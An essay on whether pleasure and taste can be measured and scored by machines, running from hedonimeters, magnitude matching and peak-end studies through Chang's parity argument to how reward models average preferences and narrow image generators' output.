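The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied differently, arguing that someone who prefers the less pleasant of two experiences because it is nobler is no longer judging by pleasure. If he is right, such preferences don't show that pleasantness can't be measured, but they do mean that pleasantness is not all Ines wants. A machine that maximised it might fill her evenings with something she enjoys more than poetry but values less.

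Pleasures may also have nothing in common to measure. A hot bath, a joke and a well-drawn fern do not seem to share any one feeling the way a hot bath and a hot stove share warmth. This counts against a simple picture described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which pleasure is a single feature of experience, and experiences are good and attractive to the extent that they have it.

Sidgwick looked for the common element in how people regard their feelings. He defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable or preferable to others. More recently, the philosopher Chris Heathwood has argued that a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants it for its own sake while having it. On accounts like these, the bath and the joke need not feel alike to both be pleasant. How pleasant each is depends on how strongly Ines favours it for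 how it feels.

This may also provide a zero point, where the feeling itself makes her want the experience neither to continue nor to stop. It does not provide equal units, because strength of wanting also needs a unit. Her choices between gambles could provide one, but only if they satisfy the conditions for a utility function.

Heathwood's account concerns desires for sensations a person is already having, so a gap between wanting and liking is a problem for it only if the gap can occur during the experience. A possible case is a smoker who badly wants the taste of a cigarette to continue but says he hardly enjoys it.

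### Comparing one person's pleasure with another's

A machine that chooses only for Ines doesn't have to compare her pleasure with anyone else's, but it may have to if Tom shares the bedroom and prefers a different pattern. A developer who averages ratings from a thousand people also makes such comparisons, because averaging treats one person's 6 as equal to another's.

Edgeworth thought that people differ in their capacity for pleasure, and that increasing total happiness could require giving more to those with greater capacity. In 1938 the economist Lionel Robbins illustrated the problem with this idea by retelling a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's view because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disagreed with the Brahmin but saw no scientific way to prove him wrong. He concluded that economists who treat people as equally capable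 of satisfaction are making an ethical assumption rather than reporting a measurement.

Edgeworth had already answered a similar doubt from the economist William Stanley Jevons. Edgeworth argued that comparing two people's pleasures raises the same kind of difficulty as comparing one's own at different times, and that more measurements can offset any greater uncertainty. More measurements reduce random errors but not consistent ones. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high will still do so after a thousand readings. Likewise, collecting more ratings from a person who uses the scale differently from everyone else won't remove that difference.

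Linda Bartoshuk, a psychologist who studies taste, found a systematic difference of this kind. Some people, whom she calls supertasters, find the chemical PROP extremely bitter, while others barely taste it. Supertasters also get stronger sensations from sugar, chilli and fat. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, supertasters and normal tasters rated the sweetness of a cola on an ordinary scale, and both groups chose a point slightly above the middle.

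Bartoshuk then asked them to adjust a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet. Normal tasters stopped at 80 decibels, but supertasters turned it up to 90, which sounds about twice as loud. The two groups had given the cola the same rating, even though it tasted much sweeter to supertasters, because each had used the scale relative to the sweetness it knew. People also use words this way, so a woman may call both childbirth and a cup of tea "very strong" without meaning that they were equally intense.

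The method, called magnitude matching, works even if people hear differently. Bartoshuk explains that differences in hearing must only have no systematic relation to differences in taste, so that the tone is equally loud to both groups on average. An alternative is a scale whose top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, not just taste. *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* reports similar results from the two methods when a hundred people used both for tastes and tones. This agreement is encouraging because the methods rest on different assumptions, though neither assumption can be proved.

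These experiments measure how intense a taste is, not how much people like it. *Psychophysics of sweet and fat perception in obesity* (Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues, 2006) reported that ordinary scales suggested obese people like sweetness no more than others do, or even less, whereas corrected scales showed them liking it more. But *Enhanced sweet taste perception in obesity*, a joint analysis from 2022, found that people with obesity gave sweet tastes higher ratings for intensity but not for liking. Correcting the scale has therefore not yet settled even the fairly simple question of whether people with obesity like sweetness more than others do.

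Magnitude matching answers part of Robbins's doubt, because it can detect differences between groups that ordinary ratings hide. It is less useful for comparing Ines with Tom. If Tom matches his delight in a pattern to a louder tone than Ines does, he may feel more delight or he may be slightly deaf. Testing him with lights and weights as well as tones would help to separate these explanations. But if all of Tom's sensations, including his delight, were twice as intense as hers, his matches would be the same as hers and the method could not detect the difference.

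### Pleasure as lived and as remembered

Edgeworth's total also conflicts with how people judge their past experiences. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds in which the water warmed slightly but still hurt. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 volunteers chose it when asked which trial to repeat.

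Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. In their first study, 154 patients rated their pain every 60 seconds and later judged the total pain of the procedure. These later judgements were strongly related to the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on the judgements.

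That study could not show that a gentler ending causes a better memory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. The patients did not know which group they were in.

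| Measure | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes, from 0 to 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain, from 0 to 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort, from 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in remembered discomfort was small but statistically significant. The difference in return rates became significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' history, reasons for the examination and results.

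Across all the patients, remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with the final pain and only 0.10 with the length of the procedure. This fits the claim that duration has little effect on memory. It fits less well with the popular rule that people average the peak and the end, because average pain had the highest correlation, at 0.56, and pain in the first three minutes had about the same correlation (0.32) as pain in the last three. The trial is better evidence that changing the end of a procedure can change how it is remembered than that the end matters most.

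As evidence that people prefer more pain, it is also weaker than the cold-water experiment. Multiplying average pain by average length gives about 99 units for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one, so the extended group does not seem to have suffered more in total. The added minutes could only increase each patient's total, but small chance differences earlier in the procedure probably hid their effect.

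The same conflict can arise over wallpaper. In the example above, the calm pattern has the higher total for a four-hour evening, 12 against 11. But if Ines remembers an evening by averaging its best and last moments, the bold pattern scores (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5 and the calm one 3. A machine should therefore choose the calm pattern if it optimises her experience as she lives it, but the bold one if it optimises the experience as she will remember it.

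More data would not settle how much weight the machine should give to total pleasantness and how much to remembered pleasantness. A better hedonimeter might confirm the totals of 11 and 12, and a longer survey might confirm that Ines remembers the bold pattern more fondly, but every possible weighting would still be consistent with those facts. The choice of weighting depends on what is good for Ines or what she has asked for.

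Remembering is an experience too. If Ines smiles whenever she thinks of the bold pattern, a hedonimeter worn all day will record those moments, and the total should include them. Including them will sometimes remove the conflict, but not in the cold-water experiment, where the volunteers chose to go through more pain and seem to have had little to gain from the memory.

Asking Ines may settle what the machine has permission to do. But her answer will draw on her memory, which is one of the two things she is being asked to judge between. Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge a similar tension in medicine between respecting patients' autonomy and recognising that their reasoning is fallible. A developer who ignores the question will probably still answer it by accident, because people usually rate things afterwards, and a model trained on their ratings will tend to favour what they remember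 as pleasant.

### Reading pleasantness from the brain and body

A machine could avoid relying on memory if it could measure pleasantness directly from moment to moment. Leknes and Tracey (2010) reported in *Pain and Pleasure* that many people hoped brain imaging would provide an objective measure of pain. Researchers have since trained models to recognise patterns of brain activity that accompany particular feelings.

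In 2024, Soo Ahn Lee and colleagues scanned 58 people while they tasted chocolate or a painfully hot chilli liquid. Their models could predict from brain activity how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was and how intense it was, using partly separate patterns within the same regions. In 2023, Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues recorded brain activity for months through electrodes implanted in four people with chronic pain. Models trained separately for each patient could predict that patient's own ratings of pain severity.

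Signals from the body are easier to collect but harder to interpret. People's palms sweat more when they are excited, whether the excitement is pleasant or not. Activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning is a better indicator of pleasantness, though people also smile out of politeness.

The implanted electrodes come closest to Edgeworth's hedonimeter, since they can follow one person's feelings over time. But the researchers trained these models on people's own ratings of pain and pleasure. If the steps on the rating scale are unequal or its zero is in the wrong place, even a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will reproduce the fault. The chocolate and chilli experiment is some evidence that the brain represents pleasure and pain in a common way, but it does not show how many units of pleasure cancel one unit of pain.

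Brain readings do not remove Robbins's doubt either. If Tom's brain responds twice as strongly as Ines's to the same pattern, that shows he enjoys it twice as much only if equal activity means equal pleasure in both of them. Even a perfect record of every moment of Ines's evening could not show whether the machine should add up those moments or go by what she remembers the next day.

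## Options that no single number can rank

To find the best option, a machine only needs scores that put the options in the right order, even if they don't measure beauty or pleasure in equal units. But some philosophers argue that certain pairs of options can't be ranked, because neither is better and yet they are not equal. If so, no single set of scores fits a person's preferences, however much data a developer collects.

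### What the numbers require

If Ines's preferences over a finite number of options are complete and transitive, scores can represent them. Each option gets one point for every option, including itself, that it equals or beats. If she prefers one option to another, it gets more points, and if she is indifferent between them, they get the same number. Any set of scores produces a complete and transitive ranking, because numbers are ordered that way, so no set of scores can match preferences that lack either property.

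Ines's ranking of the wallpapers broke transitivity because it formed a cycle. A ranking can also break completeness by having a gap, where she neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Suppose she compares a bare seaside house full of light with a crooked old cottage with dark beams, and finds neither more beautiful. Replacing the seaside house's ugly front door would make it slightly more beautiful, but she would still find neither house more beautiful than the other.

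Scoring the three options does not work. The seaside house must score less with the old door than with the new one, say 5 and 6. If the cottage scores more than 5, it ranks above the house with the old door. If it scores less than 5, it ranks below that house. If it scores exactly 5, it ranks below the house with the new door. All of these results are wrong, and replacing the 5 and the 6 with other numbers does not help. Giving each option one point for itself and one for each option it beats also fails. The house with the new door gets two points because it beats the old version, while the other two options get one each, so the cottage wrongly ranks below the house with the new door.

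### The small-improvement argument

The example matters only if people can reasonably have such preferences. Philosophers have defended this possibility since the 1970s with what Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls the small-improvement argument. Applied to the houses, and to their beauty in Ines's eyes, it goes as follows:

1. The seaside house is neither more nor less beautiful than the cottage.
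2. The seaside house with the new door is more beautiful than the seaside house with the old one.
3. The seaside house with the new door is not more beautiful than the cottage.
4. If the seaside house and the cottage were equally beautiful, anything more beautiful than the one would be more beautiful than the other. Given 2 and 3, they are not equally beautiful.
5. So the seaside house is not more beautiful than the cottage, less beautiful or equally beautiful.

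The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The obvious premises to reject are 1 and 3, since Ines might have failed to notice which house is more beautiful. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, offers another version that does not rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. She compares one career in philosophy with the same legal career at every possible salary. At a high enough salary the legal career is better, and at a low enough salary it is worse. Chang assumes that a single dollar cannot turn a worse career into a better one. So at some salary in between, the legal career must be neither better nor worse.

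Suppose the two careers were equally good at that salary. Another fifty cents would make the legal career better, and fifty cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar difference would then separate a worse career from a better one, which contradicts the assumption. So the careers are not equally good.

Chang acknowledges that this version has its own weakness because it resembles the sorites, an ancient paradox. In that paradox, removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must still be a heap. Chang denies that her argument is a sorites, but anyone who thinks "better" is vague will suspect that the assumption about the dollar is no more reliable than the one about the grain.

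### Chang's case for parity

Many philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument conclude that the options cannot be compared. Chang thinks they overlook a fourth possibility, and she argues for it with an example. She supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that a small improvement to one of them would not make him the more creative, so they are not equally creative either. She then imagines a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect that bears on creativity, then another slightly worse than that, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor.

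Mozart is clearly more creative than the sculptor Talentlessi, so the two can be compared. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Mozart must then be comparable with a slightly more creative sculptor than Talentlessi, with the next one after that, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal, some other relation must hold between them. Chang calls this relation parity, or being on a par.

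The chain of sculptors looks even more like a sorites than the salaries do, and Elson (2014) asks in *Heaps and Chains* whether it is one. If "comparable" is vague, every step may seem plausible even though the steps cannot all be true. Even without vagueness, someone who believes in incomparability can reply that comparability ends somewhere along the chain, although each sculptor differs only slightly from the last.

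In her later work Chang explains parity through the difference in value between two options. She asks whether that difference favours one of them and whether its size is zero. Lemon sorbet and apple pie are both delicious, but in such different ways that the difference between them is not zero, even though it favours neither. The difference between the sorbet and itself would be zero. *Hard Choices* also matches each relation with a fitting response.

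| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its size zero? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | No | Choose the better option |
| Equally good | No | Yes | Pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| On a par | No | No | Commit to one, which creates a new reason for choosing it, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | Does not apply | Select arbitrarily, without the guidance of reason |

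Chang thinks options are likely to be on a par when they differ greatly in kind but are similar in overall value. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie, but a full bowl of sorbet may be on a par with the pie. Most of Ines's two hundred wallpapers would therefore not be on a par with her favourites. The gaps in her ranking would arise among the few excellent ones that are beautiful in different ways.

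### Other explanations of the gap

Those who attribute the gap to ignorance hold that one house is more beautiful, or that the two are equally beautiful, and Ines does not know which is true. This explanation would make a machine's task easiest, because correct scores would exist and better evidence might reveal them. Chang replies that people have authority over some comparisons, such as whether a particular cup of coffee tastes better to them now than a cup of tea. Someone who has tasted both has all the relevant information and can still find that neither tastes better, even after a slight improvement to the tea.

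The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that a person tasting the second drink relies on a fading memory of the first. Chang replied with an example of two dresses seen side by side, and Ines can compare two wallpapers the same way. Seeing both at once supports Chang's view if the question is which pattern Ines finds more beautiful now, but not if it is which she will enjoy living with, since she could easily be wrong about that.

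John Broome explains the gap by vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, describe his example of comparing Stonehenge with a line of actual and imaginary churches, arranged by how impressive they are. Churches at one end are more impressive than Stonehenge, those at the other end are less impressive, and for some in between it is indeterminate which is more impressive. Chang says it is false that the seaside house is more beautiful than the cottage, but on Broome's view it is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

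Joseph Raz held that such options are incomparable but that choosing between them can still be rational. In his example, someone choosing between a pear and a banana for dessert wants the pear. Raz thought that this want does not make the pear the better option but can make it rational to choose it. Chang objects that if the want was relevant to the comparison, Raz counts it twice, first in finding the fruits incomparable and again in picking the pear. If it was not relevant, bringing it in changes the choice to a different one. Raz could answer that a want may guide a choice between acceptable options without being a measure of how good they are. People often seem to use their wants this way when they order from a menu.

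None of these explanations is clearly refuted. But unless the gap is due only to ignorance, a complete ranking by score will include comparisons that aren't true of Ines's preferences.

### Tossing a coin

Chang's 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!* proposes a test to distinguish parity from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. If Ines is uncertain which house is better, she may toss a coin, as if choosing between two closed boxes. She may also toss one if the houses are incomparable, because reason cannot guide the choice. If the word "beautiful" is too vague to settle the matter, she may arbitrarily choose a more precise meaning that favours either house. But if the houses are on a par, Chang says, how they compare never justifies letting a coin decide. A coin could be acceptable only for some outside reason, such as saving time.

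The test is less decisive than it looks. Uncertainty justifies tossing a coin only when the evidence is balanced. If Ines thinks there is a 70% chance that she would prefer the cottage, and a mistake either way would be equally bad, she should take the cottage. The claim about parity is also doubtful. Tossing a coin to choose a career seems wrong, but perhaps only because the stakes are so high that a person ought to keep thinking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) considers a choice between holidays in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Wang thinks this choice has the same structure as a grave one, but that an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate.

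Chang herself allows people to drift, for instance by taking the path of least resistance. But choosing the cottage because its agent rang first seems no more rational than tossing a coin.

A rule for ties does not deal with gaps either. Marwala (2019), in *Relative rationality*, imagines a traveller who can fly from Johannesburg to Cairo with either of two airlines, at the same price and with the same utility. Marwala says a machine should choose at random here to avoid a deadlock. This works for a true tie, which a small discount on one ticket would break. It would not work for Ines's houses, because their scores would hardly ever be exactly equal. A reward model might give the seaside house 7.31 and the cottage 7.29. A machine that randomises only when scores tie would then choose the seaside house every time, as though Ines preferred it.

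### What critics infer about machines

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that every machine learning system needs an objective function that reduces the good and bad aspects of an outcome to one number. Two numbers can only be greater, smaller or equal, so they cannot represent options on a par. He concludes that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve".

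Goodman also uses parity to argue against inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes what a person does and infers the objective function behind it. If Alice takes apple pie when she could have had lemon sorbet, the usual model infers that she finds the pie at least as good. It then predicts that she would choose pie with whipped cream, which she prefers to plain pie, over the sorbet. If pie and sorbet are on a par for her, neither conclusion is safe. This is a good objection to inferring so much from a single choice.

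Wang complains that Goodman and Chang do not specify which systems they mean, and focuses on agents built to pursue several objectives. Developers often have such an agent multiply its score on each objective by a weight and add up the results. The planner in a self-driving car, for example, may combine safety, comfort and progress into one score and pick the path that scores best. Once the weights are fixed, the agent can rank every pair of options by their totals, so it can never find that two options are incomparable.

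The alternative is to keep the objectives separate and look for the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. Wang argues that this does not identify gaps either. Suppose one wallpaper costs £40 and scores 9 for beauty, while another costs £39 and scores 4. Both can be on the front, because the second is cheaper, but Ines could easily choose between them. The front may also contain options between which she is indifferent, and it does not distinguish these from options with a gap between them.

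Wang's Identification Problem is this inability to tell a gap from a preference or a tie. The Resolution Problem is that, even if an agent recognised a gap, it could not form a preference by deliberating, as people often can.

Wang treats language models separately because they do not compute a weighted sum when they answer. A model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona may reply that the choice is hard, but Wang maintains that it is then playing the part of a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of its own. That may be true, but if Ines lets a model order her wallpaper, it has selected a course of action, which is enough for Moor's narrow sense of deciding. She needs the model to say "these two are equally suited to you, in different ways" when, and only when, that is so. Wang accepts that a model could learn this in theory but doubts that developers could collect reliable labels, since few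 people can tell a gap in their preferences from indifference or doubt.

Downes, responding to a column by Chang, rejects the premise that AI allows only two possible outcomes of a comparison. He says that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, as humans do, and learn people's actual values from examples. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine can follow only the values its programmers wrote down, but it does not answer the argument about scores, because Chang's complaint is that machines allow three relations and leave out a fourth. A network that weighs thousands of features still ranks every pair of houses if it gives each house a single number. Examples do not help if the people who supplied them had to click on one house or the other, because those choices cannot record the fourth relation.

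### Representing a gap

Goodman's argument has a flaw, however, because the single number used in training need not be a score for the options. A developer could show Ines many pairs of patterns and let her answer that she prefers the left one, prefers the right one, is indifferent, or finds the two "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. The developer could then train a program to predict her answers, using an objective function that counts its mistakes. That count is a single number even though "on a par" is one of the possible answers.

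Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that, because parity is not transitive, developers taking this approach would need data about pairs of options and not just about each option separately. A catalogue of two hundred patterns contains 19,900 pairs. Ines could not judge them all, so the program would have to generalise from a sample.

A simpler method is to use several utility functions at once. Wang draws on a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which a gap exists when more than one ranking is permissible. They compare the rankings to members of a jury inside one person's head. An agent could contain several reward models that weight the objectives differently, and count one option as better only when all of them agree that it is.

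Suppose Ines judges houses by their light and character, and accepts any weight on light from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on character. Checking 0.4 and 0.6 is enough, because a house that scores highest at both also scores highest at every weight in between.

| House | Light | Character | Score with 0.4 on light | Score with 0.6 on light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside house | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
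| Seaside house with new door | 9 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Seaside house with old walled garden | 9 | 6 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Cottage | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

Both functions rank the seaside house higher with the new door than without it. With or without the door, only one of them ranks it above the cottage. The agent therefore has the preferences that no single set of scores could represent. A large enough improvement removes the conflict, since both functions rank the house with the garden above the cottage.

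The method also works without weighted sums, for any finite set of options and any transitive preferences with gaps in them. A system can list every complete ranking that keeps the firm preferences and fills the gaps, then turn each ranking into scores by counting points as before. If Ines prefers one option to another, every ranking places it higher. If there is a gap between two options, some rankings place one higher and some the other. The full list could be enormous for a large catalogue, so a practical system would use a small selection of rankings and might miss some gaps.

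Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that a similar-looking method, which gives each option an interval, fails. A simple version counts one option as better only when its whole interval lies above the other's. The seaside house in the table would have an interval from 6.0 to 7.0, and the new door would move it to 6.3 to 7.2. Because these intervals overlap, the machine would not count the new door as an improvement, although it is one. A set of functions avoids this problem because it compares the two versions under one weighting at a time.

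Ines's choices could show where a set is needed. Suppose she chooses the house with the new door over the same house with the old door 95% of the time, and chooses the old-door house over the cottage half the time. The standard formula for reward models would give the old-door house and the cottage the same score, so it would predict that she also chooses the new-door house over the cottage 95% of the time. If she does so only 55% of the time, one score per house does not fit her choices.

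Uncertainty could still be the cause of the misfit. Ines's choices would show the same pattern if she were unsure how much she valued light and leaned different ways on different days. This supports Wang's claim that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a gap from doubt. The same set of functions can represent either, but one of them is correct only if Ines is in doubt, in which case she may find out which by spending a week in each house. If the houses are on a par, the functions will continue to disagree however well she knows the houses.

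### Settling a gap

In one sense, a machine can easily settle a gap by choosing at random among the options that no other option beats under every function, or by taking the cheapest of them. Neither house would be a mistake by Ines's own preferences.

Repeated choices need more care because a series of acceptable swaps can lead to a worse result. Suppose a machine manages house swaps for Ines, starting from the seaside house with the new door. It exchanges that house for the cottage, which is no worse, and then the cottage for a seaside house with the old door, which is no worse than the cottage. Ines ends up with a worse house than she had at the start, and may have paid a fee for each swap. The machine can avoid this by keeping a record of what it has given up and refusing anything worse. *Hard Choices* mentions a related remedy from decision theory called resolute choice, in which an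 agent makes a plan that takes account of past choices and sticks to it.

Wang would not say that any of this resolves the choice, because resolving it requires the agent to form a preference through deliberation that changes the agent itself. Wang says that no known technology lets machines revise their objectives as people do. Some systems make limited changes to their own reward models, but only within a framework that humans designed. Wang also doubts that giving machines more freedom would be wise, since a machine that could rewrite its goals might adopt harmful ones.

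This inability matters less than it seems when a machine acts on Ines's behalf. If the machine thought hard and came to care more about sea light, that would give Ines no reason to prefer the seaside house. The missing preference is hers, so she would have to form it herself. Cheng (2025) reports a similar point in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from a talk by Chang, who said that machines can predict how a person would commit in a hard choice but cannot make that commitment.

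Chang therefore proposes that machines recognise hard choices and hand them to a person. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, the interviewer asked her why it would matter if a machine made these choices, given that it could still do well in easy cases. She compared it with letting one's parents choose one's career, spouse and city. Each of their choices might be reasonable, but someone who always followed them would become the person their parents wanted. This objection is serious when someone delegates the choices that shape their whole life, but weak when Ines delegates only the choice of bedroom wallpaper, unless she cares about choosing it herself.

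Handing choices back to people also has drawbacks. Wang notes that a self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. The proposal works well for wallpaper because there is time to choose. The machine could reject any pattern that is worse than another under every function, then show Ines the few that remain and explain how they differ.

Chang is leading a project to build systems of this kind, which Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes as a one-year effort using simplified "toy" models. The team is working on a recruitment system that flags hard choices for a hiring committee, whose answer also shapes the algorithm. It is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to identify a person's hard choices and draw out possible commitments. The description reports no results, so it doesn't show how often such a system would recognise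 a hard choice correctly or hand back an easy one.

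## What happens when a score for taste is optimised

Premise 3 is about functions good enough to optimise, and that is a stricter standard than predicting ratings. Developers usually judge a predictor by its average error over many patterns. But a program that optimises a score uses only the pattern with the highest score, so an error in that pattern's score matters more than errors in the rest.

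Within an ordinary catalogue, the harm is limited. Suppose Ines's liking for the two hundred patterns follows a bell curve. Her favourite will typically be about 2.75 standard deviations (a common measure of spread) above her average. If a program picks the pattern with the highest score, and the scores have a correlation of 0.71 with her liking, its pick will on average be 0.71 × 2.75, or about 1.95, standard deviations above her average. That is well short of her favourite but much better than a random pick, which would average 0.

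This calculation assumes that the highest scores are as reliable as the rest, and they may not be. A score can average the tastes of people who disagree, or omit part of what a person values. Training the score only on Ines's answers would keep out other people's tastes, but the score could still omit something she cares about.

### Averaging different tastes

Suppose a hotel wants one wallpaper for all its rooms and asks a hundred guests to compare three patterns, two at a time. The table shows how much the guests would enjoy each pattern, from 0 to 10. The hotel sees only which pattern each guest picks from each pair, not these numbers.

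| Guests | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 guests, each | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40 guests, each | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Total enjoyment | 440 | 620 | 520 |

Between A and B alone, sixty guests slightly prefer A and forty strongly prefer B, so B gives more enjoyment in total. (Adding up enjoyment assumes that one guest's 6 equals another's, which Robbins doubted.) But a reward model trained on the guests' choices learns only that 60% of them pick A. Its scores must satisfy 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = 0.6, so A scores higher than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if the forty guests had barely preferred B.

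Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's answers but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, standard training ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of raters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

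A third pattern, C, is a duller version of B. Pattern A beats each of the others with 60% of the guests, so its count is 60%. Pattern B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 70%. Pattern C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, so its count is 20%. Adding C therefore moves B above A, although no guest has changed their mind about either. The model now ranks the most enjoyable pattern first, but only by luck, and it still ranks A above C even though C would give more enjoyment.

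A better training method would not solve this. If the sixty guests enjoyed A at 10 instead of 6, its total would rise to 680, making it the best choice, but every guest would give the same answers as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank options by average satisfaction, even with unlimited data.

The two rankings do agree under some conditions, for example when people's departures from the average are equally spread out for every pattern and a guest's departure on one pattern is independent of their departure on another. The danger is greatest when a majority has a mild preference and a minority strongly prefers the opposite. In an example from the same paper, most users of a university admissions chatbot have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. Training on their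 choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it.

Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always right either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also point out that raters can gain by lying. If the sixty guests falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win.

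*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how much satisfaction the Borda count can lose. It assumes that people choose with some randomness, which a number β controls. A higher β means that people pick the option they like better more reliably. With satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and enough comparisons, the Borda winner gives at least this fraction of the best option's average satisfaction:

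((2/β) × (1 − e^(−β)) / (1 + e^(−β)))²

If β is 1, people choose an option that is better by the whole length of the scale only 73% of the time, and the guaranteed fraction is 85%. If β is 5, they choose it 99% of the time, but the guaranteed fraction falls to 16%. More reliable choices give a weaker guarantee because people who choose with some randomness make more mistakes when two options are close, so their mistakes show how strongly they feel. The guaranteed fractions are worst-case figures, and the loss may usually be much smaller.

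### From a majority taste to a uniform style

Averaging is more harmful when developers use the scores to train a generator. They usually reward high-scoring outputs but penalise the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained generator produces each pattern with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the pattern's score and τ is the strength of the penalty.

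Suppose the generator was equally likely to produce A or B before this training, and A scores 0.41 higher, as in the first comparison. If τ is 1, the trained generator produces A 60% of the time, which matches the share of guests who prefer it. Lowering τ strengthens the optimisation, so A's share rises to 69% when τ is 0.5 and 98% when τ is 0.1. At 98%, the forty guests who would love B hardly ever see it.

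The hotel also does not need to use the same wallpaper throughout if it can decorate each room differently. Papering every room with A gives a total enjoyment of 440. Using A in 60% of the rooms and B in the other 40%, and assigning guests at random, would give about 512. Letting each guest have their favourite would give 680.

### Asking an image generator for something unconventional

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether image reward models still favour average taste when a user explicitly asks for something else. They had a language model, Qwen3-VL, rewrite 300 captions of everyday scenes to request features that people usually rate badly, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Several image generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

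Each reward model received the rewritten prompt and both images, and the image it scored higher counted as its choice. Guo and colleagues also tested CLIP and BLIP, which measure how well an image matches a text and were not trained on people's aesthetic preferences.

| Model | Trained on preferences? | Picked the better match |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
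| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |

HPSv3 was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Several of the other reward models were built from CLIP or BLIP, so Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training biased the models, and that the prompts were not simply too hard to understand. They accept that the reward models find images that people in general like, as their developers claim, but they object to using the scores when these conflict with what a user has asked for.

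A weakness of the reference answers is that Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and decided which image matched better. Its judgements agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5-Chat, another language model, gave the same answer in 85% of cases, so some answers are probably debatable. That could change the figures somewhat but is unlikely to explain the gap between 38% and 97%.

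PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, so preference training doesn't have to do as much harm as it seems to have done to HPSv3. The way HPSv3's developers collected their data may partly explain the difference. They accepted only raters who agreed with professional artists 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs of images where they were more than 95% confident of the raters' verdict. These filters remove careless answers, but also many cases where people with unusual tastes would disagree.

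Some generators showed the same bias. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev trained further on an earlier HPS score and on how well its images match the prompt. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary image did. Switching from the ordinary prompt to the unconventional one lowered the HPSv3 score of its images by only 1.1 points on average, compared with 3.2 for Flux Dev. This suggests that DanceFlux's images vary less with the prompt than Flux Dev's, at least in the qualities that HPSv3 measures.

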